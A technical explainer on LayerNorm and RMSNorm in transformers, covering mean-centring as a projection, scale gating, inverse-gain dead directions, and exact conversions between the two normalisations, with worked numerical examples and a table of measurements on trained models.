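# Mean-centring in LayerNorm and RMSNorm, and which directions can set the scale

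## What normalisation layers do in a transformer

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a vector of numbers for each token, and updates those vectors through a stack of layers until it can predict the next token. Before a layer uses a vector, a normalisation layer rescales it to a standard size. Of the two widely used kinds, LayerNorm subtracts the average of the vector's entries and then divides by their standard deviation, while RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both divisors depend even on parts of the vector that the next layer ignores, so one part can weaken another just by being large. Except for a single direction, the same parts of a vector can do this under LayerNorm and RMSNorm.

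### The residual stream and its readers

A transformer keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream. It has $d$ entries (1,600 in OpenAI's GPT-2 XL and 4,096 in Meta's Llama-3-8B). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

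Attention layers, which move information between tokens, alternate with MLP layers, which are small feed-forward networks that work on each token separately. Each layer takes its input from the residual stream through one set of weights, called readers, and adds its result back through another, called writers. Both terms are shorthand for matrix multiplications. The last reader is the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final stream into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary.

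A component that reads from the residual stream need not use all of it. Elhage and colleagues note that an attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer, often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions. In a stream of 1,600 entries, the head's weights therefore multiply much of the stream by zero, or nearly so.

Most recent models are pre-norm: they normalise the stream just before each layer reads it. One block of such a model, followed by the prediction at the end of the stack, looks like this:

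$$x \leftarrow x + \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(x))$$
$$x \leftarrow x + \text{MLP}(\text{Norm}(x))$$
$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\text{Norm}(x)$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream and $W_U$ is the unembedding. GPT-2 XL has 97 normalisation layers, two in each of its 48 blocks and one after the last block.

The original transformer put normalisation after each addition, so it acted on the stream itself. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared the two placements in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* and showed that the older one produces large gradients near the output at the start of training. These make a high learning rate unstable unless training begins with a slow learning-rate warm-up. On a German-to-English translation task, a model with the older placement, trained with the Adam optimiser, scored 8.45 BLEU (a standard measure of translation quality) without the warm-up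 and about 34 with it. Pre-norm models reached comparable results without the warm-up.

The placement also matters because, in a pre-norm model, the normalised vector is a temporary copy and the stream itself is not divided. A vector that an early layer writes therefore stays in the sum and counts towards the divisor at every later normalisation layer, unless something later writes its negative. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) write in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that normalisation causes each component to affect almost every component downstream.

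### The two formulas

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced LayerNorm as an alternative to batch normalisation. The older method computed its averages across a batch of training examples, which worked badly with small batches and was awkward in recurrent networks, where sequences differ in length. LayerNorm computes its averages across the entries of one vector instead, so it performs the same calculation in training and in use. In a transformer, every token gets its own mean and its own divisor. For a stream $x$ with entries $x_1, \dots, x_d$:

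$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i - \mu)^2}$$

The mean $\mu$ is a single number, which LayerNorm subtracts from every entry. The standard deviation $\sigma$ is the scale, the number that the layer divides by. The gain $\gamma$ is a learned vector with one multiplier per coordinate ($\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication), and the bias $\beta$ is a learned vector that the layer adds at the end. RMSNorm is shorter:

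$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\text{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \text{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2}$$

RMSNorm uses the root mean square as its scale and usually has no bias. Implementations of both LayerNorm and RMSNorm add a tiny constant inside the square root to avoid dividing by zero.

Sebastian Raschka, who writes explanations of language-model architectures, illustrates the difference by taking the vector $[1, 2, 3]$ and adding 10 to every entry. The table shows his example worked out with the gain set to one and the bias to zero.

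| Input | Method | Scale | Output | Third entry minus first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] | LayerNorm | 0.816 | [−1.225, 0, 1.225] | 2.449 |
| [11, 12, 13] | LayerNorm | 0.816 | [−1.225, 0, 1.225] | 2.449 |
| [1, 2, 3] | RMSNorm | 2.160 | [0.463, 0.926, 1.389] | 0.926 |
| [11, 12, 13] | RMSNorm | 12.028 | [0.915, 0.998, 1.081] | 0.166 |

The last column shows the output of a reader with weights $[-1, 0, 1]$. These weights sum to zero, so adding a constant to all three entries doesn't change the output, which is 2 for both raw vectors. The output is also the same for both vectors after LayerNorm, because subtracting the mean removes the constant. After RMSNorm, the output for the vector with the added 10s is less than a fifth of the output for the other vector, because the 10s increase the divisor.

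### Scale gating

Scale gating means weakening or strengthening everything a reader receives by changing the scale. LayerNorm allows it too, but not by adding a constant to every component. For example, adding $[3, -6, 3]$ to $[1, 2, 3]$ gives $[4, -4, 6]$. The reader with weights $[-1, 0, 1]$ still gets 2 from the raw vector, but the standard deviation rises from 0.816 to 4.320, so what the reader gets after LayerNorm falls from 2.449 to 0.463. After RMSNorm, it falls from 0.926 to 0.420.

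The reason is that the output has a fixed length. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, point out that LayerNorm's output, before gain and bias, always has length $\sqrt{d}$. The same follows for RMSNorm from its formula. In GPT-2 XL that length is 40. Suppose that the part of the stream which a reader uses has length $a$, that everything else has length $b$ and lies at right angles to it, and that the mean is zero. Then the reader's part comes out with length

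$$\sqrt{d}\,\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}}$$

With $a = 3$ and nothing else in the stream, the reader's part has the full length of 40. If $a$ stays at 3 but the other content has length 4, the reader's part shrinks to 24, and if the other content has length 8, it shrinks to about 14. The total length after normalisation is fixed, so content in one direction leaves less of it for the others.

Only the proportions of the stream affect this formula's output, so doubling every part leaves it unchanged. A given vector therefore has less influence in a long stream than in a short one, and streams get longer with depth. Gupta and colleagues ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and measured the vectors before and after each normalisation layer. The length of the stream grew from layer to layer, most extremely in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B (two open models), and varied widely between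 tokens. Normalisation cut that variation by a factor of 10 to 100. The gain and bias changed the resulting lengths only marginally, so the components that read the stream receive vectors of nearly fixed length.

One line of algebra shows how much of a normalisation layer is really non-linear. Write $W$ for a reader's weights and $\text{diag}(\gamma)$ for the matrix with the gain along its diagonal. Behind a LayerNorm the reader receives

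$$W\left(\gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta\right) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,W\,\text{diag}(\gamma)\,(x - \mu) + W\beta$$

The gain and the mean subtraction are both linear, so they merge into the weights, and the term $W\beta$ is a constant. Only the factor $1/\sigma$ remains. Baroni and colleagues likewise note that everything except division by the scale can go into neighbouring layers. Elhage and colleagues set layer normalisation aside in their analysis because, "up to a variable scaling", it merges into adjacent weights. That simplification is reasonable for many purposes, but it leaves out scale gating, which consists entirely of the variable scaling.

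Each normalisation layer computes one scale factor per token, and every component that reads the layer's output receives the same one. In an attention layer, this factor multiplies the token's query, key and value vectors alike. An attention score is the product of one token's query and another token's key, so, bias terms aside, it is multiplied by both tokens' scale factors. At the unembedding, dividing by a larger scale shrinks all the logits at once, which makes the prediction less confident without favouring any particular token. Some neurons in GPT-2's last MLP layer, called entropy neurons, appear to work this way.

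Compare this with the gating that an MLP can do by multiplication. In a gated MLP, a common variant, each hidden unit computes a product

$$h_j = f(g_j \cdot y)\,(u_j \cdot y)$$

where $y$ is the normalised stream, $g_j$ and $u_j$ are two learned weight vectors, and $f$ is a non-linear function. One factor can switch the other off. Training can set $g_j$ separately for each unit, so a model can close one unit's gate and leave its neighbour's open. The multiplier can also be exactly zero, or negative for some choices of $f$. The scale has none of this freedom. It is always positive, it applies to every reader at once, and it depends only on the size of the stream (after centring, in LayerNorm). It can make a signal small, but it cannot remove it or flip its sign. Strengthening is harder than weakening, because the only way to lower the scale is to take something out of the stream. That is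 at least possible: Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads clear space by writing the negative of what they read.

Scale gating has the advantage of needing no weights to read the gating signal. The scale responds to any content that remains after centring, whether or not any weights read it, while an MLP gate responds only to directions that $g_j$ reads.

These indirect effects are substantial in practice. Baroni and colleagues calculated the direct effect of each attention head in GPT-2 Small on the logit of the correct next token in two ways. The exact method removes the head's output from the final stream, normalises again and measures the change in the logit. The other method, a common approximation, keeps the scale at its original value. Over 1,000 sequences of text, the two results differed on average by about 49% of the size of the exact effect. The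 calculations differ only in the final scale, so this error comes entirely from ignoring the head's influence on it. This does not show that the heads use the scale for anything, because a head that writes a large vector will change the scale whether or not training favoured that change.

### Where RMSNorm came from, and which models use it

Zhang and Sennrich proposed RMSNorm in 2019 as a faster alternative to LayerNorm. They argued that LayerNorm's extra computation offset some of the training speedup it was supposed to bring, particularly in recurrent networks. LayerNorm makes a network insensitive to both shifting and rescaling its inputs. They hypothesised that insensitivity to shifting is dispensable, so RMSNorm rescales the inputs without subtracting their mean. Across several tasks and architectures, they reported performance comparable to LayerNorm's, with running times 7% to 64%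 shorter.

Those savings do not carry over directly to a large language model. Raschka notes that RMSNorm saves one pass over the vector's entries and usually a bias, but that matrix multiplications in the attention and MLP layers take up most of the computation, and fused GPU code makes either kind of normalisation fast. A model the size of Llama-3-8B, with 32 blocks and 65 normalisation layers, avoids only about 266,000 bias parameters out of 8 billion. He also points out that new architectures usually change the normalisation together with the position embeddings, the feed-forward layers, the optimiser settings and the training data, so the success of models with RMSNorm does not establish that RMSNorm made them better.

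In 2019, Zhang and Sennrich tested whether networks train about as well without re-centring. That test also doesn't settle the question of gating, because two networks can reach the same loss and still differ in what they do with a direction that one deletes and the other keeps.

Older model families mostly use LayerNorm, and newer ones mostly use RMSNorm. Gupta and colleagues list GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Pythia (a family of open models that EleutherAI trained for research) as using LayerNorm, and Llama-2 and Llama-3 as using RMSNorm. Raschka also says that many modern language models use RMSNorm. Much of the early the interpretability research was done on GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm.

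The type of normalisation is a separate choice from its placement. GPT-2 and Llama are both pre-norm, but OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, applies RMSNorm after the attention and feed-forward layers (Raschka, 2026, *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog*). The pre-norm formulas above do not describe models with this placement.

LayerNorm is probably still in use. Command A+, which Cohere released in May 2026, appears to use it. Cohere's model card, *command a plus 05 2026* (2026), gives 218 billion parameters, of which 25 billion are active for any one token. Hugging Face's *Cohere2 MoE*, the documentation for the matching configuration class, lists a constant for "the layer normalization layers". In vLLM, a library for running language models, the code for Cohere's Command models uses a class named LayerNorm to normalise queries and keys. These names are indirect evidence,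 since programmers sometimes use "layer norm" loosely for both LayerNorm and RMSNorm.

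## Mean-centring removes one fixed direction

Subtracting the mean from every entry of a vector removes the vector's component along one direction. Write $\mathbf{1}$ for the vector whose $d$ entries are all 1, which points along the uniform direction. The mean of a stream $x$ is then $\mu = \mathbf{1}^\top x / d$, and subtracting it from every entry gives

$$x - \mu\mathbf{1} = x - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top x = Px, \qquad P = I - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

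The matrix $P$ is a projection that maps $\mathbf{1}$ to zero and leaves any vector whose entries sum to zero unchanged. From $[11, 12, 13]$, it removes $[12, 12, 12]$ and leaves $[-1, 0, 1]$. $P$ contains no learned weights, so all 97 normalisation layers of GPT-2 XL remove the same direction from every token's vector.

Brody, Alon and Yahav showed in 2023 that LayerNorm's output, before gain and bias, is perpendicular to $\mathbf{1}$. Gupta and colleagues build on that result and describe LayerNorm as removing the component along $\mathbf{1}$, scaling the rest to length one, and multiplying by $\sqrt{d}$. In three dimensions, LayerNorm's outputs therefore lie on a circle, while RMSNorm's can lie anywhere on a sphere.

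The gain and bias cannot restore the mean that the subtraction removed. Gupta and colleagues contrast this with batch normalisation, which uses the same mean and variance for every example, so a learned gain and bias can undo the normalisation if that helps the network. LayerNorm computes a new mean for each token, and no fixed gain and bias can restore them all. LayerNorm also gives identical outputs for $[1, 2, 3]$ and $[11, 12, 13]$, so no later computation on the output can distinguish them. In a pre-norm model the mean stays in the residual stream, but every component that reads the stream does so through a LayerNorm, so none receives the mean.

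### How the two scales are related

The stream splits into two parts, $x = \mu\mathbf{1} + Px$. They are at right angles, because the entries of $Px$ sum to zero. By Pythagoras, the squared length of $x$ is the sum of the squared lengths of the parts, which are $d\mu^2$ and $d\sigma^2$. Dividing by $d$ gives

$$\text{RMS}(x)^2 = \mu^2 + \sigma^2$$

By this identity, the two scales differ only in whether they include the squared mean. *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses the identity in its definition of LayerNorm, writing the variance as the mean square minus the squared mean. For $[11, 12, 13]$, the mean square is 144.67, of which 144 is the squared mean and 0.67 is the variance.

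For the same stream, RMSNorm's scale is never smaller than LayerNorm's, and the two are equal when the mean is zero. The ratio of RMSNorm's scale to LayerNorm's is $\sqrt{1 + (\mu/\sigma)^2}$, so a small mean has little effect. RMSNorm's scale is 0.5% larger when the mean is a tenth of the standard deviation, and 41% larger when the mean equals the standard deviation.

Equivalently, if $\theta$ is the angle between $x$ and the uniform direction, then $|\mu| = \text{RMS}(x)\,|\cos\theta|$ and $\sigma = \text{RMS}(x)\sin\theta$. At 80 degrees, LayerNorm's scale is 98.5% of RMSNorm's. How much omitting the mean subtraction matters for a model therefore depends on how far its streams lean towards the uniform direction. Gupta and colleagues report that on average they lean very little.

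### The direction lost at the input and the direction lost at the output

LayerNorm subtracts the mean before it applies its gain, so the direction it removes from its input usually differs from the direction in which its output never varies.

LayerNorm always removes the uniform direction $\mathbf{1}$ from its input, so adding any multiple of $\mathbf{1}$ to the stream leaves the output unchanged, whatever the gain.

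For the output side, let $n = Px/\sigma$ be the vector just before the gain, so that entry $i$ of the output is $y_i = \gamma_i n_i + \beta_i$. Divide each output entry by its gain and add up the results:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{y_i}{\gamma_i} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} n_i + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\beta_i}{\gamma_i} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\beta_i}{\gamma_i}$$

The entries of $n$ sum to zero, so only the bias term remains. It is the same for every token, so the output's component along the inverse gain, $\gamma^{-1} = (1/\gamma_1, \dots, 1/\gamma_d)$, is constant. *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (Shirodkar and Narayanan, 2026) gives essentially this proof. The result comes from a longer theory in *Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) about the directions in which a network's parameters can move with almost no effect on its predictions.

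The proof holds only if every gain is non-zero. If $\gamma_i$ is zero, output entry $i$ always equals $\beta_i$, so the output has zero variance along that coordinate's axis.

With gains of 1, 2 and 4 and no bias, LayerNorm maps $[1, 2, 3]$ to $[-1.225, 0, 4.899]$ and $[4, -4, 6]$ to $[0.463, -2.777, 3.703]$. The entries of these outputs sum to 3.674 and 1.389, so the output varies along the uniform direction. Weighting the entries by the reciprocals of the gains, 1, ½ and ¼, makes both sums zero, so neither output has a component along $[1, ½, ¼]$.

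A reader whose weights are proportional to the inverse gain thus receives the same number for every token. LoRA fine-tunes a model by adding small low-rank matrices to its weights. Shirodkar and Narayanan conclude that any capacity LoRA places along the inverse gain can learn only a bias. The distinction between the two directions disappears if an analyst first merges the gain into the readers' weights, because the merged weights act on $n$, whose zero-variance direction is the uniform one.

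RMSNorm has no counterpart on either side. On the input side, adding a large enough multiple of any vector $u$ pulls the output towards $\sqrt{d}\,\gamma \odot u/\lVert u\rVert$, whatever the stream was before, so no direction can be added without effect. On the output side, suppose that the entries of the stream are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Dividing by the root mean square spreads these streams evenly over a sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$, on which every direction has a variance of exactly 1. After the gain, the variance along a unit vector $v$ is

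$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \gamma_i^2 v_i^2$$

This is positive for every $v$ as long as no gain is zero, so no formula based on the gain alone can identify a direction that has zero variance for every distribution of inputs. A particular RMSNorm model may still leave some direction unused, but that would result from its training, and its gain would not identify the direction.

Centring also makes some of the next layer's parameters redundant. If an $m$-by-$d$ matrix multiplies LayerNorm's output directly, without gain or bias, adding the same constant to every entry in a row of the matrix doesn't change the result, because the entries of LayerNorm's output sum to zero. This makes $m$ of the $md$ parameters redundant, or one in 4,096 for a matrix with 4,096 columns. *The Geometric Cost of Normalization* (Chun, 2026) proves that this lowers the matrix's learning coefficient by $m/2$, from $md/2$ to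 $m(d-1)/2$, and that RMSNorm causes no drop. The learning coefficient measures a model's effective number of parameters in singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics. The proof covers single linear layers with squared loss, and Chun only conjectures that the same drop occurs at each layer of a deep network. In small simulations with $m = 4$, the estimated drop was close to the predicted 2 at every input width. At $m = 10$, the estimates split into two clusters with a median of 3.68 instead of the predicted 5, which Chun treats as a failure of the estimator.

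### The inverse gain in trained models

Shirodkar and Narayanan looked for the inverse-gain direction in 14 pretrained transformers, nine with LayerNorm and five with RMSNorm. The set includes language and vision models with 160 million to 35 billion parameters. They ran Wikipedia text or ImageNet pictures through each model, recorded the output of its final normalisation layer, and computed the direction in which that output varied least. They then compared this direction with the inverse gain, which they read from the weights.

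With random initial weights, the cosine between the two directions was at least 0.9999 in all nine LayerNorm models (a cosine of 1 means that they coincide). But every gain is 1 before training, so the inverse gain is the uniform direction, and only trained models can show a difference between them. The table gives the absolute values of the cosines for the trained models. Pythia, Qwen and Gemma are language models, and the rest are vision models.

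| Model | Normalisation | Cosine with inverse gain | Cosine with uniform direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | LayerNorm | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Pythia-1B | LayerNorm | 1.000 | 0.991 |
| DINOv3-ViT-S | LayerNorm | 1.000 | 0.986 |
| SigLIP2-base | LayerNorm | 1.000 | 0.975 |
| ViT-MAE-base | LayerNorm | 1.000 | 0.962 |
| V-JEPA 2 ViT-L | LayerNorm | 1.000 | 0.932 |
| DINOv2-base | LayerNorm | 1.000 | 0.536 |
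| DINOv3-ViT-L | LayerNorm | 1.000 | 0.043 |
| ViT-B/16 | LayerNorm | 1.000 | 0.007 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | RMSNorm | 0.029 | 0.013 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | RMSNorm | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | RMSNorm | 0.004 | 0.035 |
| Gemma4-E4B | RMSNorm | 0.080 | 0.010 |
| Gemma4-31B | RMSNorm | 0.097 | 0.013 |

In all nine LayerNorm models, the direction of least variance follows the inverse gain. In three vision models this direction is far from uniform, because their gains are very uneven and inverting them magnifies the small ones. DINOv2-base has a slightly negative gain in one coordinate, DINOv3-ViT-L has one that is exactly zero, and the gains of ViT-B/16 are widely spread. A single gain of 0.01 among 767 gains of 1 would lower the cosine between the inverse gain and the uniform direction to about 0.30. For ViT-B/16, which has width 768, the cosine is 0.007. Some of its gains are probably negative,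 since positive gains could not produce a cosine below $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036.

In the two Pythia models, the output's lost direction stays much closer to uniform. Shirodkar and Narayanan followed Pythia-1B through eight checkpoints, from the first training step to the last. The lost direction's cosine with the inverse gain was at least 0.998 at every checkpoint, while its cosine with the uniform direction fell from 1.000 to 0.991, an angle of just under 8 degrees, as the gains became less equal. Treating the lost direction as uniform is therefore a small error for the final layer of a model like this, but the error is larger in the vision models, so the assumption is not safe in general.

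In all five RMSNorm models, the cosine between the least-used direction and the inverse gain is at most 0.10. Two random directions typically have a cosine of around $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is between 0.01 and 0.03 at these widths. The two Gemma values are roughly four and seven times that, so the gain may be slightly related to the least-used direction in those models, but the two directions are far from aligned.

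Algebra guarantees the LayerNorm result for any input. In five of the vision models, replacing the pictures with random noise changed the cosine by less than a millionth. The match is therefore mostly a check on the measurement, and Shirodkar and Narayanan recommend it for that purpose, because if the measured direction does not match the inverse gain, something in the procedure is wrong. They also claim that the test identifies a model's type of normalisation from its parameters alone. That seems too strong, because an RMSNorm model also has an inverse gain, and finding out whether the output varies along it requires either activations or the model's code.

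The measurement has to subtract the average output over all tokens, whereas LayerNorm subtracts the mean within each token. Without that step, the bias adds a constant component along the inverse gain, which looks like activity. In ViT-B/16, skipping the step lowers the cosine from 1.000 to 0.54.

The same issue affects a claim about training. Shirodkar and Narayanan write in their abstract that training deepens the inverse-gain direction about a thousandfold, which suggests that the output along it becomes even smaller. In their appendix, however, this factor compares two directions in the trained model. At the input to the first attention layer of trained Pythia-70M, the average squared output is 2.40 along the inverse gain and 0.00196 along the quietest direction, about 1,200 times less.

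These averages do not subtract the mean over tokens. The variance along the inverse gain is exactly zero, before and after training, so no other direction can have less. The whole 2.40 must therefore be the square of a constant that comes from the learned bias, which is zero at initialisation. The comparison does show that the trained model has some other direction in which the normalised stream stays close to zero.

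### Rewriting a LayerNorm model with RMSNorm

Because nothing in a pre-norm LayerNorm model reads the mean of the stream, one can add any multiple of $\mathbf{1}$ to the stream at any depth without changing what the model computes. Jiang and colleagues use this freedom to keep the mean at zero everywhere, at which point LayerNorm and RMSNorm are the same operation. Their conversion takes three changes:

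1. Centre the initial embeddings, replacing $x_0$ with $Px_0$.
2. Centre every writer. If a layer's last step is $Ah + b$, replace $A$ with $PA$ and $b$ with $Pb$. In practice this means subtracting from each column of $A$ that column's own mean.
3. Replace each LayerNorm with RMSNorm.

To see why this is exact, suppose that at some depth the original model has the stream $x$ and the converted one has $Px$. Since $Px$ has zero mean, the scale identity implies that its root mean square equals $\sigma$, the standard deviation of $x$. Both models therefore compute $Px/\sigma$ before the gain, and the layers that read the stream receive the same input. If the original layer adds $f$ to the stream, the converted layer adds $Pf$, and the new streams are $x + f$ and $Px + Pf = P(x+f)$. The same relation holds at each later depth up to the unembedding, so the logits agree. The small constant inside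 the square root doesn't affect this result if both models use the same one.

Converting LayerNorm to RMSNorm leaves the gain unchanged. If the RMSNorm has no bias, LayerNorm's bias $\beta$ can be absorbed by adding $W\beta$ to the bias of each layer that reads the normalised output, where $W$ is that layer's weight matrix. If the unembedding has no bias, as is often the case, the converted model needs a new bias there.

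Jiang and colleagues note that the stream keeps a zero mean if and only if the embeddings and the output of every layer are centred. If any one of these were uncentred, it would leave a mean in the stream that counted towards the scale of every later RMSNorm. The conversion also requires everything that reads from the stream to do so through a LayerNorm. A layout that normalises only after each layer, as OLMo 2's does, would not qualify, because its layers read the stream directly, including its mean. GPT-2 uses one matrix as both its embedding and its unembedding, but only the embedding should be centred, so the converted model generally has to store two different matrices.

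The equivalence extends to training only if the writers stay centred. Jiang and colleagues ensure this by letting the optimiser update the original writer weights and recomputing the centred versions as training goes on. If a model were converted once and then trained like any other RMSNorm model, nothing would keep the writers centred, and the uniform direction could come back into use. They therefore distinguish their converted models from models such as LLaMA, which have RMSNorm but no centring, although both kinds can run on the same code once training is over. They report a modest reduction of 1% to 10% in training and inference time.

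One entry of a centred stream is also redundant, since the last entry is always minus the sum of the others. Jiang and colleagues drop the last entry and introduce a modified RMSNorm that reconstructs it, so the stream shrinks from $d$ to $d-1$ numbers without losing information.

SliceGPT, which Ashkboos and colleagues published in 2024, suggests a way to reach the same size with ordinary RMSNorm. It compresses language models by deleting rows and columns of their weight matrices. According to Shirodkar and Narayanan, it also moves LayerNorm's projection into the adjacent weights, relying on the fact that RMSNorm without a gain treats all directions alike, so rotating a vector before normalising it gives the same result as rotating it afterwards. One can therefore merge the gain into the readers and rotate the centred stream so that the uniform direction becomes the last coordinate axis.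 The last entry is then always zero, so one can remove it. This leaves an RMSNorm transformer of width $d-1$, with a constant factor of $\sqrt{d/(d-1)}$ absorbed into the readers because the normalised vectors are slightly shorter. GPT-2 XL, with 1,600 entries, becomes an RMSNorm model with 1,599.

### Why the reverse needs an extra coordinate

Turning an RMSNorm model into a LayerNorm model of the same width fails in general. Splitting the stream as before gives

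$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{\mu\mathbf{1} + Px}{\sqrt{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}}$$

The mean of the residual stream affects RMSNorm's output through both the numerator, where later layers can use it, and the scale. LayerNorm subtracts the mean first, so its output doesn't depend on it. Swapping one formula for the other therefore changes the result whenever the stream has a nonzero mean.

Storing the stream in a different form does not help. Suppose the new model stores $Tx$ instead of $x$, for some $d$-by-$d$ matrix $T$. If $T$ is invertible, some vector $u$ satisfies $Tu = \mathbf{1}$. If it isn't, some non-zero $u$ satisfies $Tu = 0$. In both cases, adding $u$ to the original stream doesn't change what the LayerNorm model reads, but it does change the normalised stream in the RMSNorm model, as adding any direction does. The conversion can work only if the original streams have no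 component along some direction. In the models that Jiang and colleagues construct, for example, every stream has zero mean, so the two formulas already agree.

One more coordinate removes the obstacle. The vectors with zero mean in $d+1$ dimensions form a $d$-dimensional space, which has room for a full copy of the original stream. With $d = 2$, for instance, one can store $[a, b]$ as

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{2}}\,[1, -1, 0] + \frac{b}{\sqrt{6}}\,[1, 1, -2]$$

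The vector $[3, 4]$ becomes $[3.754, -0.488, -3.266]$, which has a mean of zero and the same length, 5. LayerNorm's mean subtraction therefore doesn't change the new vector, whose standard deviation is a fixed multiple, $\sqrt{2/3}$, of the root mean square of $[3, 4]$. The weights that read the normalised vector can absorb that factor along with the original gain. In the same way, a LayerNorm model with 4,097 entries per token could reproduce Llama-3-8B, which has 4,096, including any scale gating that Llama-3-8B performs.

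## Directions that change the scale without being read

Whether a direction can act as a gate depends on both the normalisation layer and the reader, because one reader may ignore content that another uses. The classification of directions below, the dimension count and the formula for a gate's strength are derived here from the definitions of LayerNorm and RMSNorm, using some published results.

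### Read, scale-only and inert directions

Let $W$ be a reader's weights and $G = \text{diag}(\gamma)$ the matrix with the gain along its diagonal. Set aside the constant $W\beta$ for the moment. Since each scale is a length divided by $\sqrt{d}$, the reader receives

$$\text{LayerNorm:}\quad \sqrt{d}\,\frac{WGPx}{\lVert Px\rVert} \qquad\qquad \text{RMSNorm:}\quad \sqrt{d}\,\frac{WGx}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

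LayerNorm differs from RMSNorm only in using $Px$ in place of $x$. *GLF-Q* (2026), which presents a method for storing vision transformers at lower numerical precision, writes LayerNorm this way, as RMSNorm of the centred vector followed by gain and bias. Any result about RMSNorm therefore applies to LayerNorm once we centre the stream and everything added to it.

Suppose a component adds a nonzero vector $v$ to the stream. If this changes the numerator, $v$ is a read direction for this reader. If it changes only the denominator, $v$ is a scale-only direction. If it changes neither, $v$ is inert.

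| Direction $v$ | LayerNorm | RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Read | $WGPv \neq 0$ | $WGv \neq 0$ |
| Scale-only | $WGPv = 0$ and $Pv \neq 0$ | $WGv = 0$ |
| Inert | $Pv = 0$ | none |

A read direction usually changes the scale too, so it both adds content and weakens what was already there. A scale-only direction changes the scale for every non-zero amount added except one. Under RMSNorm, adding $tv$ to $x$ changes the squared length by $2t\,(x\cdot v) + t^2\lVert v\rVert^2$, which is zero for non-zero $t$ only when $t = -2\,(x\cdot v)/\lVert v\rVert^2$. At that value, the write reverses the sign of the stream's component along $v$ without changing that component's size.

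Under LayerNorm, $Pv = 0$ only when $v$ is a multiple of the uniform direction $\mathbf{1}$. Adding such a vector has no effect on any reader, whatever the weights and gain. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) rely on this in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* when they centre GPT-2's MLP writers before analysing them.

Under RMSNorm, the uniform direction always changes the scale, and a reader with weights $W$ also reads it unless $WG\mathbf{1} = \mathbf{0}$. Multiplying the gain matrix $G$ by a vector of ones gives the gain vector $\gamma$, so $WG\mathbf{1} = W\gamma$. The uniform direction is therefore a gate for a reader exactly when every row of $W$ is orthogonal to $\gamma$. If all gains are equal, this means the weights in each row sum to zero.

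Random weights usually don't satisfy this condition. If the entries of $W$ are drawn independently with mean zero and the gains are all one, the reader typically responds to the uniform direction about as strongly as to any other. The uniform direction can act as a gate under RMSNorm, but training would have to adjust the reader's weights to make it do so.

### A four-dimensional example

The stream $x = (3, -1, -1, -1)$ has mean zero, so LayerNorm and RMSNorm both divide it by $\sqrt{3}$. A reader with weights $(1, -1, 0, 0)$ subtracts the second entry from the first. With all gains equal to one, the result is 4 on the raw stream and $4/\sqrt{3} \approx 2.309$ after either normalisation.

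Adding 3 to every entry gives $(6, 2, 2, 2)$. LayerNorm removes the added 3s, so the reader's output is still 2.309. RMSNorm keeps them, so its scale doubles to $\sqrt{12}$ and the output halves to 1.155. Because the reader's weights sum to zero, the uniform direction affects the output under RMSNorm only by changing the scale, and it has no effect under LayerNorm.

Adding $\sqrt{6}\,(0, 0, 1, -1)$ instead gives approximately $(3, -1, 1.449, -3.449)$. This time the mean is zero, so the scale rises to $\sqrt{6}$ in both LayerNorm and RMSNorm. The reader does not use the last two entries, but the larger scale changes its output to 1.633 in both cases.

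With weights $(1, 1, 0, 0)$, which do not sum to zero, the reader initially outputs 1.155. Adding 3 to every entry leaves this output unchanged under LayerNorm but raises it to 2.309 under RMSNorm. The larger scale reduces the original signal's contribution to 0.577, as a gate would, and the added 3s contribute 1.732. Subtracting 3 from every entry instead gives −1.155 under RMSNorm. A direction that changed only the scale could not flip the sign. The table lists these outputs and one more case.

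| Added to (3, −1, −1, −1) | Reader (1, −1, 0, 0), LayerNorm | Reader (1, −1, 0, 0), RMSNorm | Reader (1, 1, 0, 0), LayerNorm | Reader (1, 1, 0, 0), RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2.309 | 2.309 | 1.155 | 1.155 |
| (3, 3, 3, 3) | 2.309 | 1.155 | 1.155 | 2.309 |
| (−3, −3, −3, −3) | 2.309 | 1.155 | 1.155 | −1.155 |
| √6 · (0, 0, 1, −1) | 1.633 | 1.633 | 0.816 | 0.816 |
| (0, 0, 3, 3) | 2.667 | 1.886 | −0.667 | 0.943 |

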